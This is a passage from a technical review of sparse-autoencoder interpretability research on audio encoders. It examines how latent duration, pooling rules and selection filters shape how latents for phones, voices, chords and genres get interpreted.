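How long a latent stays active is poor evidence of how long the sound it represents lasts, for two reasons. First, a latent can be active during a neighboring phone. An 80-millisecond [b] activates three latents for a total of 240 milliseconds, two of them only before or after the [b] sounds. Each stays active for the length of the phone during which it occurs, so the "next phone voiced" latent lasts as long as the vowel before the [b], not the [b] itself. Second, separate periods of activity can merge. In "husband", [z] and [b] are adjacent, so the "voiced" latent would stay active across both.

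Density would not distinguish the three latents. Except at the edges of a recording, every voiced consonant is the current, previous and next phone once each, so the latents have almost the same number of runs and, if neighbouring phones are of similar length, similar densities. A person who listens to the strongest examples of "next phone voiced" will hear various vowels and may call it a vowel latent. Comparing the latent only with the phone label of the same frame would support that mistake, but also comparing it with the labels of the phones before and after would reveal it.

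Training could also produce latents that cover several features at once, because a sparsity budget favours them. A latent for a whole phone, like those that Koriagin and his co-authors found in CosyVoice 3, takes up one place in the budget, while separate features take up several. The same pressure could produce latents for sequences of phones. The 44 phones that Choi and his colleagues use for TIMIT give 44² = 1,936 possible pairs and 44³ = 85,184 triples. A dictionary of 6,144 latents has room for every pair but only a small fraction of the triples, and many combinations never occur in English. It could therefore plausibly include latents such as "[s] before a rounded vowel", but not a separate latent for every phone with each combination of neighbours.

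The prediction is most certain for late layers of WavLM and less certain for wav2vec 2.0. It also needs adjusting for models that generate sound in order. CosyVoice 3 has no access to later speech tokens when it produces each one, so a "next phone" latent can draw only on the text prompt and what the preceding speech makes likely. MusicGen has the same restriction. If its text prompt does not specify a note, a latent active before the onset would reflect a prediction, and the predicted note may not occur in the generated music.

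## What per-frame sparse autoencoders find in speech encoders

Latents for neighbouring phones are still only a prediction, because researchers who trained SAEs on speech encoders looked for other things. Aparin and colleagues searched most widely. They trained a separate SAE on each of the 12 encoder layers in both HuBERT-base and Whisper-small, and looked for latents that match events and attributes of very different durations, from the start of speech to a speaker's accent.

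### Training and stability

Each training step used 2,500 frames (50 seconds of audio) drawn at random from a buffer that held about 83 minutes. The 200,000 steps add up to 500 million frames, or just under 2,800 hours. About 40 per cent of the frames came from speech, 45 per cent from music and 15 per cent from other sounds, such as domestic noise and sneezing.

Aparin and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs on HuBERT to test how much the latents depend on the random start of training. They counted a latent as found again if the frames on which it and a latent in the other dictionary were both active made up more than half of the frames on which either was active. They counted duplicates within a single dictionary by the same criterion. The results below are for 500 recordings of read speech.

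| Layer | HuBERT latents found again | Share of 6,144 | Duplicates in HuBERT | Duplicates in Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% | 27 | 793 |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% | 47 | 755 |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% | 102 | 787 |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% | 352 | 221 |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% | 219 | 230 |

According to the paper's summary, over half of the latents are stable, but this is true of layers 10 and 12 and not of the earlier ones. On recordings of sound events, only 30 per cent of the latents in layer 12 had a match. There was almost no agreement between HuBERT and Whisper, with 180 matches between their final layers.

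The criterion is harder to meet for brief latents. Suppose two latents both mark the same four-frame phone, but one starts two frames later. They share two frames out of six, so they fail. If both mark a ten-second property with the same delay, they share 498 frames out of 502. Some of the instability in the early layers could therefore come from small differences in timing, although the study has no measurement that would confirm this.

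### Where speech starts and stops

The shortest events for which Aparin and colleagues report latents are the beginning and end of speech. They took the frames on which a latent was active, cut out one second of spectrogram around each and averaged the pieces. The latent marks a beginning if the energy in the average lies to the right of the centre, and an end if it lies to the left. They found one latent of each kind in layer 11 of HuBERT and similar ones in several layers of both encoders. They describe the pair as marking the edges of speech in one place and the edges of words in another. The difference matters because a ten-second recording may have only a few stretches of speech but some thirty words.

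Each HuBERT frame takes in 25 milliseconds of sound, which rarely shows whether the speaker was silent a moment earlier, so these latents must depend on context that attention has added by layer 11.

*Feature Discovery in Audio Models* (Sadov, November 2024) reports similar latents in SAEs on several Whisper models. Sadov listened to the strongest examples of individual latents. In the largest Whisper, one latent was active at the start of speech after a silence and another in the silence before speech. The second is active before the event it is named for, as a "next phone" latent would be. Another was active in gaps between words where a comma would go. When Sadov multiplied its strength by 100, the transcript filled with commas, so Whisper does use this direction for punctuation. These are single examples that Sadov picked by ear, without counting how often each latent was active elsewhere.

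### The score for phones

Aparin and colleagues aligned 1,000 audiobook recordings with their transcripts to give every frame a phone label. They gave a latent a phone's label if more than half of the frames on which the latent was active had that label. On a test set of 1,000 recordings, they counted a frame as correct if at least one of its active latents had the right label. In the final layers, 92 per cent of frames were correct in Whisper and 89 per cent in HuBERT.

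This rule ignores wrong labels, and with a sparsity budget of 50 there is room for many of them. The labelling step only requires a latent to be right on just over half of its frames. If *j* labelled latents are active in a frame, each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that the frame counts as correct is

$$1 - (1-p)^{\,j} .$$

With *p* = 0.5, three latents give a score of 87.5 per cent and four give 93.8 per cent. A dictionary whose labels were wrong almost half the time could therefore score about 90 per cent. Even with labels assigned at random among 39 equally common phones, where *p* is 1/39, 20 labelled latents would give a score of about 41 per cent and 50 would give 73 per cent. These figures only indicate how lenient the rule is, because real errors are not independent and the researchers applied a threshold that reduces the number of latents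 counted as active.

The rule also hides errors of duration. If a latent for [s] stays active for three frames of the following vowel, those frames still count as correct as long as a vowel latent is also active. Like the training loss, the score gives long phones more weight than short ones. A fairer test would allow each frame only one label, for example the label of its strongest labelled latent, and compare the result with shuffled labels. The published figures do show that, for most frames, the dictionary includes an active latent that occurs with the right phone more often than with all other phones combined.

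### Laughter and whispering

Laughter lasts from a fraction of a second to several seconds, and a speaker may whisper for a whole utterance. To find latents for such sounds, Aparin and colleagues tested on 1,000 labelled samples whether a suitable threshold on a single latent could separate the samples with a given label from the rest. They accepted a latent if its F1 score was above 0.5. F1 combines the share of selected samples that have the label with the share of samples with the label that are selected.

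Whispering passed in layers 1 to 5 of HuBERT, and the best latent, in layer 4, reached 0.6. A latent with this score could find 60 per cent of the whispered samples while 40 per cent of its selections were wrong. Laughter passed in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and in layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper. Sighs and sneezes also had latents, but breathing and animal sounds had no reliable ones. The paper shows the activity of some of these latents above spectrograms for comparison by eye. It does not report what share of a laugh or a whispered sentence the latents cover, and a latent that is active for a tenth of every laugh could pass the test.

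Another of their methods removes timing altogether. They collected all the frames on which a latent exceeded a threshold, joined them end to end, cut the result into two-second pieces and used a captioning model to describe each piece. This produced sensible names for long sounds, such as ringing alarms and birdsong, but failed for phones. Two seconds hold 100 frames, so if a latent is active for four frames at a time, each piece contains 25 fragments from different places. A latent for the syllable "ba" was captioned "a man is speaking", and they note that a vowel repeated by many voices can be mistaken for a conversation.

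### Accent, gender and background noise

Aparin and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers to identify four properties of whole recordings: the speaker's gender, whether the speech was clean or noisy, which of five English accents the speaker had, and which of five emotions the speech expressed. They ranked the latents by Fisher score, which is high when the class averages are far apart relative to the spread within each class. They then either kept only the highest-ranked latents or removed only those, rebuilt the activations from the remaining latents, and trained a new classifier on the rebuilt activations.

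For the two-way tasks, gender and noise, 10 to 150 latents captured most of the information. Removing a property completely required deleting far more latents, about 2,000 for accent. The researchers conclude that the encoders store these properties redundantly and spread them over many latents, because an accent shows in phones, rhythm and intonation.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different tasks. The five-class tasks, which include accent, took 500 to 3,000 latents to classify, so accent may take about as many latents to classify as to erase. The vowel experiments allow a closer comparison. In recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet, one or two latents were enough to tell one vowel from the others, but the researchers had to delete 1,152 latents, or 19 per cent, before the letter "A" became almost unrecognisable. The other vowels remained recognisable until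 the researchers had deleted over 27 per cent.

Some gap of this kind is to be expected for any property that leaves faint traces in many latents. Let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the average strength of latent *i* in male and in female voices, measured in standard deviations. If the latents vary independently and follow normal distributions, the best classifier has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^{\,2}}\right),$$

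where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ten latents with a difference of 1 give 94 per cent. A thousand latents with a difference of only 0.1 also give 94 per cent, because the sum of squares is 10 in both cases. Deleting the ten strong latents would therefore leave the classifier as accurate as it was with those ten alone. Classification needs one good set of latents, while erasure must remove every set that would do.

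The number of latents that must be deleted for erasure also depends on the classifier, so it is not a fixed property of the encoder. The figure of 1,152 comes from a classifier that could put large weights on faint differences. With the usual penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), deleting 160 to 400 latents was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the classifier without the penalty as the stricter test, but they warn that it is numerically unstable because there are more latents than training recordings.

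### Redundant copies or latents tied to content

The counts would look much the same if the dictionary had no general latent for a female voice but had one for [a] in a female voice, another for [s] in a female voice, and so on, each active only while its phone lasts. These latents would not be redundant in the sense of encoding the same thing at the same time. A few of them would be enough to classify a recording, because [a] occurs in almost every sentence and Aparin and colleagues keep each latent's maximum over the recording. Erasing the attribute would require deleting all of them.

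The sparsity budget allows only about 50 active latents per frame, so the 2,000 accent latents cannot all be simultaneous copies. Even if all 50 were accent latents, it would take 40 frames for each of the 2,000 to be active once. In the final layers, fewer than 4 per cent of latents share most of their active frames with another latent, which is further evidence against simultaneous copies.

How often individual latents were active is consistent with this too. In layers 6 and 7 of both encoders, some latents were active at least once in every recording, but hardly any were active on more than about half of the frames in speech, music or other sounds. A latent for "a person is speaking" that stayed active throughout each utterance would be active on more than half of the speech frames. A latent for female voices might not be, because only about half of the recordings would contain one. This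 is therefore evidence against always-active latents for properties that nearly all recordings share, but not against those for rarer voices or rooms. When comparing latents with listeners' brain activity, Aparin and colleagues also noticed that many latents were active mostly on one vowel but not on every instance of it. Something besides the vowel must also affect when they are active, possibly the speaker's voice or the neighbouring phones.

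Simple splitting by phone does not explain how many latents erasure required, though. One latent for each combination of 39 phones and five accents makes 195, a tenth of that number. The rest could come from finer splits, such as latents tied to single speakers or phone sequences, or from faint traces of accent that an unrestricted classifier picks up. Accent is also a poor test case because, unlike the effect of a microphone, it is not present in every frame. Speakers of two accents may pronounce [m] identically and differ only in their vowels, so even the best dictionary would spread accent over phone latents. Gender and background noise would make a better test. One could find the latents that separate noisy from clean speech in frames of a single vowel, then check whether the same latents do so during [s]. Redundant copies would separate the two during both sounds, while content-specific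 latents would do so only during the vowel.

Splitting is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the 2,000 latents, in the broad sense that they are active at different times. It is unknown whether they are split by phone in particular.

A steering experiment (changing latents while the model runs) also concerns a property of whole recordings. Whisper sometimes produces a transcript for recordings that contain no speech. Aparin and colleagues selected the 100 latents that best predicted this error and shifted each by a fixed amount in every frame. Because the decoder is linear, a shift α**s** of the latents changes the rebuilt activation by

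$$\hat{x}(z + \alpha s) - \hat{x}(z) = \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}\, s ,$$

which is the same vector in every frame. The share of non-speech recordings that Whisper took for speech fell from 37 to 11 per cent, averaged over three collections, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. A vector computed without the SAE, from the difference between average activations, lowered the share only to about 22 per cent. On one collection, however, passing the activations through the SAE without any shift already reduced it from 51 to 36 per cent. The experiment shows that a constant vector can change how Whisper treats a whole recording. It does not require any of the 100 latents to be naturally active throughout one.

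### Counting by frame and by recording

Aparin and colleagues came closest to studying duration when they counted latents that specialise in speech, music or other sounds. For each type of audio, they measured the share of frames on which a latent was active and the share of recordings in which it was active at least once. A latent counted as specialised by frame if its share for one type exceeded the others by at least 4 percentage points. For recordings, the margin had to be at least 30 points.

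In Whisper, the share of speech latents counted by recording peaked at about 13 per cent in the middle layers and dropped to a few per cent between layers 6 and 7. Counted by frame, the share rose from about 2 to 3.5 per cent between the same layers. The researchers attribute this to some layers representing speech more locally. HuBERT had more speech latents than Whisper by recording but fewer by frame, so they infer that HuBERT is more sensitive to global properties of the audio.

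The margins make this reading doubtful. If 39 phones share the frames of speech, the average phone fills 2.6 per cent of them. A latent that marks such a phone perfectly and is never active in music cannot reach a margin of 4 points when measured by frame. It passes easily when measured by recording, because most utterances contain the phone. The count by frame leaves out most latents for brief sounds and favours those active often or for long stretches, so an increase in that count is weak evidence for more local coding.

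The drop in the count by recording also has a simpler possible cause. A recording counts if a latent is active in just one frame, so if latents in layer 7 were occasionally active in music, perhaps during singing, they would lose their specialisation by recording even if their behaviour in speech had not changed. The matching of latents between layers does not single out the step from layer 4 to layer 7 either. In Whisper, 1,296 latents in layer 4 had a counterpart in layer 7, but only 634 latents in layer 7 had one in layer 10. Something does change in the middle of Whisper's encoder, but one would have to measure how long speech latents stay active to tell whether that duration gets shorter there.

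### Evidence from other encoders and designs

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained an SAE on the last layer of HuBERT-large, using 762,438 frames (about 4.2 hours) from TIMIT. The dictionary had 4,096 latents, and an L1 penalty kept about 3 per cent of them, roughly 120, active in each frame. Parra examined the ten latents whose strength varied most. Four were strongest on affricates (the first sound of "chip", for example), others were stronger on stops than on vowels, and three were active in all classes of sounds.

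Parra also plotted when these ten latents were active and describes the pattern as short bursts, like the firing of nerve cells. The plots mark only the frames on which a latent exceeds its own 99th percentile. Every latent therefore appears active on 1 per cent of frames, even one that never switches off. The grouping of the marks could still be informative, but Parra did not measure how long the bursts last. A run of four frames would suggest a phone, while a run of 165 frames would be as long as an average TIMIT recording.

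In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, by contrast, Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025) averaged all the frames of each recording before training, so their SAEs received one vector per recording. They state that temporal structure is not their concern. The data were ten hours of singing by 20 professionals, and the task was to recognise ten techniques, such as vibrato and trill. They used four encoders: HuBERT, WavLM, the music model MERT and AST, which was trained to tag sounds. Their dictionaries had 2,048 latents, of which between 20 and 512 were active.

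Classifiers on the original averaged activations recognised the technique in 82 per cent of cases for AST, 76 for MERT and about 73 for HuBERT and WavLM, each at its best layer. SAEs preserved most of this accuracy. For AST, it remained stable with about 100 active latents and fell sharply with 20. Sparser dictionaries needed fewer latents to predict measurements such as pitch and loudness. Mariotte and colleagues found that pitch was best represented in the early layers of HuBERT and WavLM, and the resonances that distinguish vowels in the last.

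Vibrato is a regular wavering of pitch, so averaging the pitch over a recording would cancel it out. A classifier can still recognise techniques from averaged vectors, which suggests that the encoders represent the wavering as a state within each frame. But these SAEs cannot distinguish a property present throughout a recording from one strongly present in a tenth of it, because both can give the same average.

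In *Difference in Task Performance on Sparse Speech Representations*, Peng, Chen and Hain (2026) returned to single frames and varied the sparsity budget, the number of latents that can be active in each frame. They trained TopK SAEs with up to 4,608 latents and budgets from 32 to 256 on the last layers of WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, using 360 hours of audiobooks. In the largest WavLM dictionary, raising the budget from 32 to 256 reduced the phone error rate from 6.5 to 4.7 per cent but lowered speaker identification accuracy from 58.1 to 53.3 per cent. For HuBERT, speaker identification was best with a budget of 32 or 64, depending on dictionary size.

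Peng and colleagues attribute this to speaker identification gaining more from discarding irrelevant information. Another possible explanation is that a tight limit on active latents favours latents that combine a phone with a voice. These would keep voices apart but spread each phone over many latents, making phones harder to recognise. Peng and colleagues did not examine individual latents or how long they were active, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

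*Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, a paper by Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, audited seven audio encoders with SAEs and transcoders. Transcoders use sparse latents to predict the next layer's activation from the current one. They explained up to 99.8 per cent of the variance, yet in the small Whisper model none of the links between layers was specific to one class of sound. In CLAP-HTSAT, an encoder trained to match audio with text, the evidence for a label was concentrated in about eight latents on average. Speech encoders spread it over larger sets of latents with mixed meanings, which is consistent with the large number of latents that Aparin and colleagues had to delete. The audit's measures compare layers, classes and damaged recordings, but not durations.

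One result nevertheless bears on always-present attributes. When Batra and colleagues corrupted the sound, the small Whisper's activations kept roughly the same direction, but the latents the classifier relied on became inactive, and its score dropped more than with any other encoder. One would expect this if some latents stood for a sound in clean conditions and others for the same sound in noise. It could also happen if latents for the noise used up part of the budget of active latents and displaced weaker ones. Comparing the latents active on the same phone before and after the corruption would help separate these explanations. The new latents should differ from phone to phone under the first and be the same for every phone under the second.

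## How pooling over a clip changes what a latent seems to track

A 20-millisecond frame is too short to judge by ear, so researchers who want to name a latent either listen to a short window around its strongest frame or score whole clips and listen to the highest-scoring ones. Scoring a clip requires pooling, which reduces a latent's values over many frames to one number. The pooling rule affects which clips researchers hear, and so what they name the latent.

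### Four pooling rules

If a latent has strengths *z*₁ to *z*_T in a clip of *T* frames, the common rules are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} z_t, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_t z_t, \qquad \text{count} = \sum_t \mathbf{1}[z_t > 0],$$

and "active at least once", which is 1 if any *z*ₜ is above zero and 0 otherwise. (The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't.) The count divided by *T* is the duty cycle. The mean equals the duty cycle multiplied by the average strength while the latent is active.

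Suppose one latent responds to three ten-second clips, each of 500 frames, as follows.

| Clip | Active frames | Strength while active | Mean | Maximum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum hit | 5 | 8 | 0.08 | 8 | 5 |
| Held chord | 250 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 250 |
| Background hum | 500 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 500 |

Ranking latents by their maximum activation over the clip puts the drum hit first, ranking by mean activation puts the held chord first, and ranking by the number of active frames puts the hum first. Recording only whether a latent was active at least once cannot rank them, because all three get the same value.

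Work on sound event detection gives some evidence that these preferences matter in practice. Tsubaki, Imoto and Ono (2022), in *Joint Analysis of Acoustic Scenes and Sound Events with Weakly labeled Data*, trained detectors on ten-second clips whose labels name the sounds but not their times. With maximum pooling the F1 score for keyboard typing was 12.1 per cent, against 10.7 with the mean. For large vehicles, which make longer sounds, the mean was only slightly better, at 14.8 per cent against 14.6. The maximum also ignores repetition, so when clips are ranked, one with a single snare hit can score as high as one with forty. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) points out that with maximum pooling only one frame per recording contributes to training, so a detector can easily miss other occurrences of the same event.

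Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, compared ranking rules on SAEs for Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. For each latent, they took the four highest-ranked clips, had one model caption them and another summarise what the captions shared, and compared the resulting names with the labels of a sound collection. The F1 score was 0.42 when they ranked clips by mean activation, 0.45 by duty cycle and 0.60 by the product of the two. Duty cycle is already a factor in the mean, so the product includes it squared and strongly favours clips in which the latent is active throughout. In the example above, the hum would rank first with 0.6, ahead of the chord with 0.5. Faisal and colleagues argue that a high mean over a brief stretch doesn't guarantee that a sound is consistently present. That is reasonable for long sounds, but the captions describe entire clips, so the test favours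 latents that stay active for longer.

Maximum pooling has a different side effect in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, a study of speech generators by Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026). They pool each latent by its maximum over an utterance, then name it by comparing utterances where it is strong with utterances where it is zero throughout. This method cannot name a latent that is active in every utterance, because it has no zero utterances to compare. Of the 92 latents in their initial sample whose names passed all the automatic checks, 72 stood for groups of similar voices. One active frame is enough to give an utterance a nonzero score, so this result doesn't show that the 72 stay active while the person speaks. Diwan and colleagues leave variation over time to future work.

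The maximum also tends to grow with the number of frames, because a longer utterance has more chances for a high value. Pooled latents can therefore predict an utterance's length even if no single frame does. This may partly explain why two latents in one layer of Qwen3-TTS predicted duration well, but steering with them barely changed it.

### How one density can look universal or selective

"Active at least once" is the rule most sensitive to how a latent's active frames are grouped. Take a latent with a density of 1 per cent and clips of 500 frames. If every frame has an independent 1 per cent chance of being active, the share of clips with at least one active frame is

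$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Now suppose that the latent is active in runs of five frames. At the same density there is on average one run per clip, and if runs start at random, the share of clips with at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. More generally, for density *f*, clips of *N* frames and runs of *L* frames, the share is roughly

$$1 - e^{-fN/L},$$

as long as runs are short compared with the clip. The last column of the table shows the highest density at which a latent would still be active in no more than a quarter of the clips.

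| Length of each run | Runs per clip at 1% density | Clips with at least one active frame | Highest density for a 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (20 ms) | 5 | 99.3% | 0.06% |
| 5 frames (100 ms) | 1 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 25 frames (0.5 s) | 0.2 | 18% | 1.4% |
| Whole clip (10 s) | 0.01 | 1% | 25% |

All four latents take up the same number of places in the sparsity budget, but by this measure one looks universal and another highly selective. The measure also depends on clip length. The latent with five-frame runs would be active in about 10 per cent of one-second clips and 95 per cent of 30-second clips.

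### Latents in MusicGen

In one study, Singh and colleagues used the "active at least once" rule to decide which latents to keep and the mean to choose the clips that define them. They ran about 160,000 music clips, most about ten seconds long, through MusicGen-Small and MusicGen-Large without text prompts. They took activations from five layers of each model (2, 6, 12, 18 and 22 in the small one, and 2, 12, 24, 36 and 46 in the large one). They trained four SAEs on each layer, combining budgets of 32 or 100 with dictionaries 4 or 32 times the size of the activation. This gave 40 SAEs with about 1.1 million latents in total.

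Before trying to name any latents, Singh and colleagues discarded those active in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 25 per cent of the validation clips. This left 4,697 latents, about 0.4 per cent of the total. All but 170 came from the large model, and half came from a single SAE on its second layer.

For each remaining latent, Singh and colleagues selected the ten clips that activated it most. They joined the clips and prompted Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to name the musical property the clips shared. Separately, they ran classifiers from the Essentia audio library, which assign tags for genre, mood and instrument. They then used the audio-text encoder CLAP to score how well each label fitted the clips. In the large model, labels for latents in later layers fitted better on average.

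Some latents correspond to familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord, hardstyle techno and rock guitar solos. Others correspond to categories with no standard name, such as electronic beeps or a single sustained note on any instrument. Related latents also appeared in different layers. A latent for folk drones on wind instruments in layer 12 shared five of its ten top clips with one for Eastern European folk wind music in layer 36.

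Eighty people then judged the labels, 40 for each labelling method. They heard three clips that activated each latent, chose the best of several candidate labels and rated their confidence. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the Essentia tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. Participants heard no clips in which the latent was inactive, so a label that suits most music could also have scored well.

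Singh and colleagues added a latent's direction to the activations of MusicGen-Large while it generated music from the prompt "Simple melody". They based the size of the addition on the latent's strongest natural activation. Measured by CLAP, the output moved closer to the latent's top clips for 268 of 1,071 latents, or 25 per cent, with a range of 15 to 35 per cent across SAEs. In a matching test with latents drawn from the 50 that steered best, ten listeners picked the steered clip as the match for the target 66 times out of 100, against 17 each for the unsteered clip and one steered in a random direction. Some latents clearly affect what MusicGen plays. But the added vector is the same at every step, as in Aparin and colleagues' steering of Whisper, so the test provides no information about duration.

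### Effects of the 25 per cent rule

Singh and colleagues set the upper limit because they expect a latent active in more than a quarter of tracks to respond to a diffuse mixture of things and be hard to interpret. They describe the thresholds as heuristic and cite earlier SAE work on a protein model. The limit is also useful in practice, because if a property occurs in most music, ten clips that share it will share many other things, and neither a person nor Gemini can easily tell which one the latent follows.

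The filter also removes latents that are clear but common. A latent that marked every snare hit and nothing else would fail if snares occur in more than a quarter of the clips. Under random firing, the limit is equivalent to an average of 0.3 active frames per clip, or a density of 0.06 per cent. Seven of the eight combinations of model, budget and dictionary size have a higher mean density, so an average latent in them could pass only if its active frames were grouped in runs or concentrated in certain tracks. But density alone does not explain how many latents pass. For MusicGen-Large with the bigger dictionary, the budget of 100 gives three times the mean density of the budget of 32, yet more than six times as many latents passed (3,286 against 502).

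Singh and colleagues set the activation threshold at zero, so very weak activations also count. TopK activates 32 or 100 latents in nearly every frame, even in near silence, when none has a strong value. A latent could therefore exceed the 25 per cent limit through faint activations mostly unrelated to what it mainly represents. A higher threshold would reduce this problem.

A latent for a property that lasts the whole track passes the filter if between 1 and 25 per cent of tracks have that property. Harpsichord music may well fall in this range, but drum kits and the sound of a common recording technique may be too widespread. By design, the filter excludes any attribute shared by most of the collection, even if a single latent represents it exactly.

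The selection therefore helps to explain why so many named latents stand for genres and instruments. The filter tends to keep latents for properties that fill a minority of tracks, the mean is higher for clips where the latent is active for longer, and the Essentia tags mostly describe whole clips. As a result, the 4,697 latents are a poor sample of the durations that MusicGen represents, though this doesn't make the harpsichord latent less real.

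### Listening windows

Playing only a short window around the strongest frame avoids some of these problems, but it can hide how long a latent stays active. An intonation unit lasts about 1.7 seconds on average, so the one-second clips that Koriagin and colleagues use for labelling cannot show that a latent follows a typical unit from beginning to end. A latent that is active throughout the window may last one second or thirty. A ten-second clip can contain too much, because a listener who hears 25 notes cannot tell which of them activated the latent. Joining up the active frames, as Aparin and colleagues did, does not show how long each activation lasted.

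A listener could hear each example twice, once as a one-second window and once in full, while watching a plot of the latent's strength over time. The plot matters most because it shows when the latent starts and stops.

### Chord latents from aligned SAEs

Lin and Xia (2026) do look at such plots in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*. They studied MuQ and MusicFM, two music encoders that produce 25 frames per second, on 30-second segments. They made copies of each segment, shifted in pitch by one semitone at a time, and trained three SAEs together, one per copy. All three had to use the same set of latents at every frame, which encourages latent 500, for example, to represent a C major chord in one SAE and a C sharp major chord in the next.

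Lin and Xia then look for the latent in the original SAE whose direction best matches the shifted version, which gives each latent a successor one semitone higher. Following these successors produced closed rings of twelve latents, including one for major chords and one for minor chords in both encoders. Once a person has identified one latent in a ring, they can identify the others from their order.

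In plots over time, many of these latents switch on and off near the annotated chord changes, though in a C minor song their activity was broader and spilled into neighbouring chords. To recognise chords, Lin and Xia smoothed the activations over nine frames (360 milliseconds) and averaged them between chord boundaries. On a collection of Chinese pop songs, this method with MuQ gave the correct chord root for 85 per cent of the time using the true boundaries, and 80 per cent using boundaries estimated from a latent that responds to chord changes.

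A third ring, found only in MuQ, shows what pooling can hide. Its latents indicate the key, which usually holds for a whole song, but each is active only during the chord built on the fourth note of the scale. In a song in B flat major, the relevant latent is active on E flat chords and inactive on other chords. Averaging the ring's latents over 30 seconds and choosing the strongest gave the right key signature for 50 per cent of segments in the largest test collection, compared with 48 per cent for a supervised linear classifier and about 8 per cent for guessing. Someone who saw only the averages would reasonably call the latent in this example a B flat major latent and assume that it stays active throughout the song. Lin and Xia make a similar criticism of earlier studies, which pooled over time before testing for key.

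The alignment ties together pitch-shifted copies of the same frame, never successive frames, so it does not bring time into the training. An ordinary SAE did nearly as well at chords, with 84 per cent against 85 for the aligned SAEs, once a supervised classifier had helped pick out its chord latents. Lin and Xia describe how models combine frames over time as an open question.

### Reporting a latent's time scale

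Four measurements, made before pooling, would describe how long a latent stays active. The first two are its density and its duty cycle in the recordings where it appears.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the average run length of SAE latents in text models, and most of their method carries over to audio. A latent that is active independently on a fraction *f* of frames has runs of average length 1/(1 − *f*) by chance, so a dense latent has longer runs even if its activity doesn't depend on order. To separate the effect of density from that of order, they shuffled the positions within each text, which preserves the duty cycle but destroys the order. In Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, runs of the most active latents averaged 1.1 tokens at the first layer and grew to 1.8 with depth. After shuffling, the averages stayed between 1.1 and 1.3.

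A latent near the activation threshold can switch off for a single step and then come back on. For a typical latent, this happened after 5 to 11 per cent of runs, and bridging these gaps lengthened the average run by 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the layer. In audio, it would make sense to report run lengths in milliseconds both with and without bridging. If a run reaches the edge of a recording, its measured length is only a lower bound.

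Autocorrelation covers longer spans, including events that recur after a pause. Cagnetta and Acevedo compute it for entire activations, as the average similarity between two positions a given distance apart. For a single latent, a simple equivalent is the probability of being active τ frames later, given that it is active now:

$$R(\tau) = P(z_{t+\tau} > 0 \mid z_t > 0).$$

The [s] sounds and the deep voice had the same density in an earlier example, but they look quite different after pooling. The table assumes ten-second utterances at 50 Hz, with the [s] sounds distributed uniformly at random.

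| Latent | Density | Duty cycle | Average run | Active 40 ms later | Active 1 s later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random firing | 5% | 5% | 1.05 frames | 5% | 5% |
| [s] | 5% | 5% | 5 frames | about 60% | about 5% |
| Deep voice | 5% | 100% | 500 frames | 100% | 100% |

In the text models, the autocorrelation of the deepest layers levelled off across the whole context instead of falling to zero. Cagnetta and Acevedo traced this plateau to an offset shared by all the tokens of a text, and it vanished when they subtracted each text's mean activation. A voice or a room should produce a similar plateau in audio, so autocorrelation is worth computing both before and after subtracting the recording's mean.

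## Where voice and recording conditions sit in the activations

A model could represent a voice or a microphone as an offset, one vector added to the activations at every frame, like the one Cagnetta and Acevedo found in text models. Researchers can test this without an SAE by averaging activations, subtracting the averages and checking what remains.

### The offset model

Let *x*ᵤ,ₜ be the activation at frame *t* of recording *u*. The offset model assumes that

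$$x_{u,t} = \mu + o_u + c_{u,t},$$

where μ is the mean over the whole corpus and *o*ᵤ is the recording's offset, which is the same in every frame. The last term, *c*ᵤ,ₜ, is the changing content, such as the phones, and it averages to roughly zero over a long recording. Subtracting the recording's own mean then gives

$$x_{u,t} - \bar{x}_u = c_{u,t} - \bar{c}_u ,$$

so the offset cancels, and the voice should go with it.

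The leftover term, the average content, shrinks as recordings get longer. If phones were independent, the standard deviation of an average over *n* phones would be 1/√*n* of that for a single phone. That is 10 per cent for a ten-second recording with 100 phones, but 29 per cent for a one-second clip with 12. Subtracting the mean of a short clip therefore also removes part of what the person said.

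Speech engineers used this subtraction long before neural encoders existed, to cancel the effect of a microphone. A microphone multiplies the strength of each frequency by a fixed factor, and on a logarithmic scale a factor becomes an added constant:

$$\log |Y(f,t)| = \log |H(f)| + \log |X(f,t)| .$$

Here *X* is the speech, *H* the microphone's response and *Y* the recording. Subtracting the log spectrum's mean over time at each frequency removes *H*, along with the average spectrum of the speech. Engineers usually do this on a compact transform of the log spectrum and call it cepstral mean subtraction. The microphone adds a constant to the log spectrum for physical reasons, but nothing guarantees that its effect on the activations is still a constant after a dozen nonlinear layers.

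If the offset model holds for voices, subtracting a speaker's offset should prevent even a powerful classifier from identifying the speaker, and replacing it with another speaker's offset should convert the voice. The offset should also be the same vector in a pause as in a vowel.

### Subtracting the mean

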